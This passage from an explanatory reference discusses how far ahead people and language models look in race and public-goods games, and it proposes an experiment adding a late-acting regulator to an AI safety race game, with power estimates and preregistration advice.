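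Anticipating a regulator also requires reasoning backward from a later event, and the evidence on whether AI models do this is mixed. Teo had Qwen 2.5 models contribute to a shared fund over several rounds. A self-interested player gains nothing from contributing in the final round, since there is no future cooperation to protect. The models contributed more when the end of the game was uncertain, but they did not cut their contributions in a known last round. Teo cites another 2026 study in which 25 models did stop cooperating in the last round. Stopping then takes only one step of backward reasoning, and a player who repeated that reasoning for each earlier round would never contribute.

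### What this implies for race models

The people in Fernández Domingos and Han's race fit neither the assumption that players consider only the current round nor the assumption that they foresee everything. A player who considered only the current round would always have been unsafe, because that earns more points whatever the rival does. Participants were safe about 40% of the time, so they either gave some weight to the future or disliked choosing an option labelled "unsafe". But if they had foreseen everything, the 60% and 90% groups would have behaved in opposite ways. An imitation model fitted the results best when its players barely responded to payoffs. In that model, a player has a 52.5% chance of copying a strategy that earns 10 points more, which is close to random.

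A model of people in a race should probably include some who look ahead and others who mostly react, and should show how its predictions change with the proportion of each. The mix is less important in the worked model of a late-moving regulator, where the rival's plans hardly matter, so thinking one or two steps ahead is probably enough. Assuming perfect foresight is much riskier in the hold-up game, where the rival's plans matter a great deal.

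For language models, no general assumption is safe. Their foresight varies with the model, the game and the wording of the instructions.

### The missing experiment

None of these experiments has a regulator that steps in late and responds to what players have done. A brief literature search found no other race experiment with one. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest that future versions of their race could add monitoring, liability or a coordinated slowdown.

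The following design is this reference's own, and its numbers are only illustrative. It keeps their race and adds a regulator that acts once, immediately after the fifth round, which every pair reaches. By then each player must have made a required number of safe choices and pays 10 points for each one it is short. Players start with 50 points so that they can always pay. Before the first round, the researchers assign each pair to one of three groups:

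- **No regulator.** The race is unchanged.
- **A fixed later rule.** Participants learn that the required number will be three.
- **A responsive later rule.** They learn that the required number will be one more than the average number of safe choices in their pair.

In the 60% and 90% groups of the original race, people chose safely in about two rounds out of five. The responsive rule would therefore require about three safe choices, roughly as many as the fixed rule. But under the fixed rule, each safe choice up to the third saves a player 10 points, while under the responsive rule a safe choice saves only 5 because it also raises the requirement by half a choice. The number of safe choices in the first five rounds should then show what kind of foresight participants have.

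| Participants' foresight | Safe choices under the fixed rule | Safe choices under the responsive rule |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Same as with no regulator | Same as with no regulator |
| Fixed-rule anticipation | More | About as many as under the fixed rule |
| Responsive-rule anticipation | More | More than with no regulator, but fewer than under the fixed rule |

The first round shows most clearly how far ahead people and AI agents look, because nobody has yet seen a rival's move. In later rounds, their choices reflect both foresight and reactions to the rival.

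Researchers could test whether the rival's foresight matters by having some participants play against choices recorded from the group with no regulator, and telling them that this rival had never heard of the rule. In another version, the regulator could drop the rule if a pair had made too few safe choices to meet it cheaply. Participants who anticipated this would have a reason to make fewer safe choices, as in the hold-up game.

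It would also help to ask half of the participants, but not the rest, what requirement they expect, because the question itself may prompt people to look ahead. Pham and colleagues cite a study in which language models coordinated better when they had to predict the other player's move before choosing their own.

The experiment would need more people than the original, in which the 10% and 60% groups differed by about a third of a standard deviation. By a standard calculation, researchers need about 140 independent participants per group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large. The difference between the fixed and responsive rules may well be only half as large, and detecting it would then take about 540 per group.

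Running the same test on language models would cost far less, but the low cost makes it easy to try many prompts and report the one with the most striking result. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) argues that researchers should publish their plans in advance, as many already do for experiments on people. Before running the test, they should also check that each model can calculate how much it will lose under the rule.

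### Online participants, chatbots and AI companies

People often object that students and chatbots are not AI laboratories with policy teams. The objection is fair, although the participants in the human race came from an online platform and needn't have been students. They had two minutes for each choice and competed for £2. A large AI developer has lawyers who read bills, months to plan and billions of dollars at stake, so it is unlikely to overlook a law with a published start date. OpenAI's early response to the Illinois audit bill and the industrial landowners in Michael's study also suggest that professional organisations look further ahead.

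However, people can know about a later consequence without acting on it. Participants in the race could see their risk throughout, yet they seem to have responded mainly to their rival. Similarly, a policy team can tell a company what a rule will require, but the executives who set release dates may still hurry when a competitor launches a new model. The experiments are therefore a reasonable warning against assuming that companies act on everything they know, but much weaker evidence that companies fail to see regulation coming.

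Researchers could reduce the gap by running the missing experiment with teams of people who do this work, such as engineers and policy staff from AI companies. Results for language models may also become directly relevant. Buscemi and colleagues consider the possibility that companies will use AI agents to help draft governance guidelines. If a company relied on such agents to plan for regulation, its plans would depend on how far ahead the agents look.
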